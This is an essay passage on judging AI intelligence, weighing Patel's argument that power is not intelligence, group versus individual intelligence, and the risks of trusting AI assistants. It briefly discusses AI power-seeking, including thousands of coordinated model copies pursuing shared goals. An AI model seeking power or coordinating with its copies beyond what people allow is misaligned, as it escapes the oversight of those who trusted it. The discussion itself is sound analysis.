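It's too early to know which effect will be stronger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are advancing quickly and getting harder to measure. The rapid progress is a reason not to treat a failure in the summer of 2026 as a lasting limit. Kirgis and colleagues found that letting the model reason for longer improved its literature review and writing, although the main failures remained. The growing difficulty of measurement makes the question harder to settle soon, since judgement was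 already one of the hardest abilities to test.

### Success without intelligence

We could test judgement indirectly by looking at who succeeds in the world, since a person who keeps getting what they want is presumably judging something well. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, thinks this gets intelligence wrong. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, he argues, then "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived", and today's most powerful politicians come close behind him.

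Patel doesn't deny that powerful people are competent. But they owe much of their success to authority and trust, which let them get many others to cooperate. An American president can achieve more than any physicist because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, whatever the quality of the president's own thinking. If we define intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent.

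This is a good objection to judging intelligence by success, but Legg and Hutter's definition can largely avoid it, because the definition counts results in every environment. Stalin did extremely well in one environment, and nobody knows how he would have done in others. A fair comparison would require everyone to start from the same position, and historical figures never did.

Patel also distinguishes the intelligence of a group from that of its members. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. The economist Garett Jones has argued that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Patel therefore expects companies run by AI to outcompete others in the normal way, and thinks this more likely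 than a single AI outwitting everybody. He accepts that an AI could seek power, but doubts that training it to excel at jobs like programming will do much to make it powerful.

A reader of the essay replied that AI doesn't face the same division between thinkers and leaders. Few people have both a physicist's knowledge and a president's authority, but one AI might combine scientific knowledge with social skill. It could also run as thousands of nearly identical copies that work towards the same goals. The reader is right that a group of copies could have some of the advantages of a country full of inventors. But copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots. If thousands of agents all mistake a faulty experiment for a discovery, they won't correct each other the way a mixed group of people might.

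The harm an unwise machine could do depends on its power as well as its intelligence, and it doesn't have to outwit anyone to gain power if people give it willingly. A household might trust its assistant with the savings and the front-door key because it has always brought the milk, and only see how it uses its judgement when the shop is unexpectedly shut.
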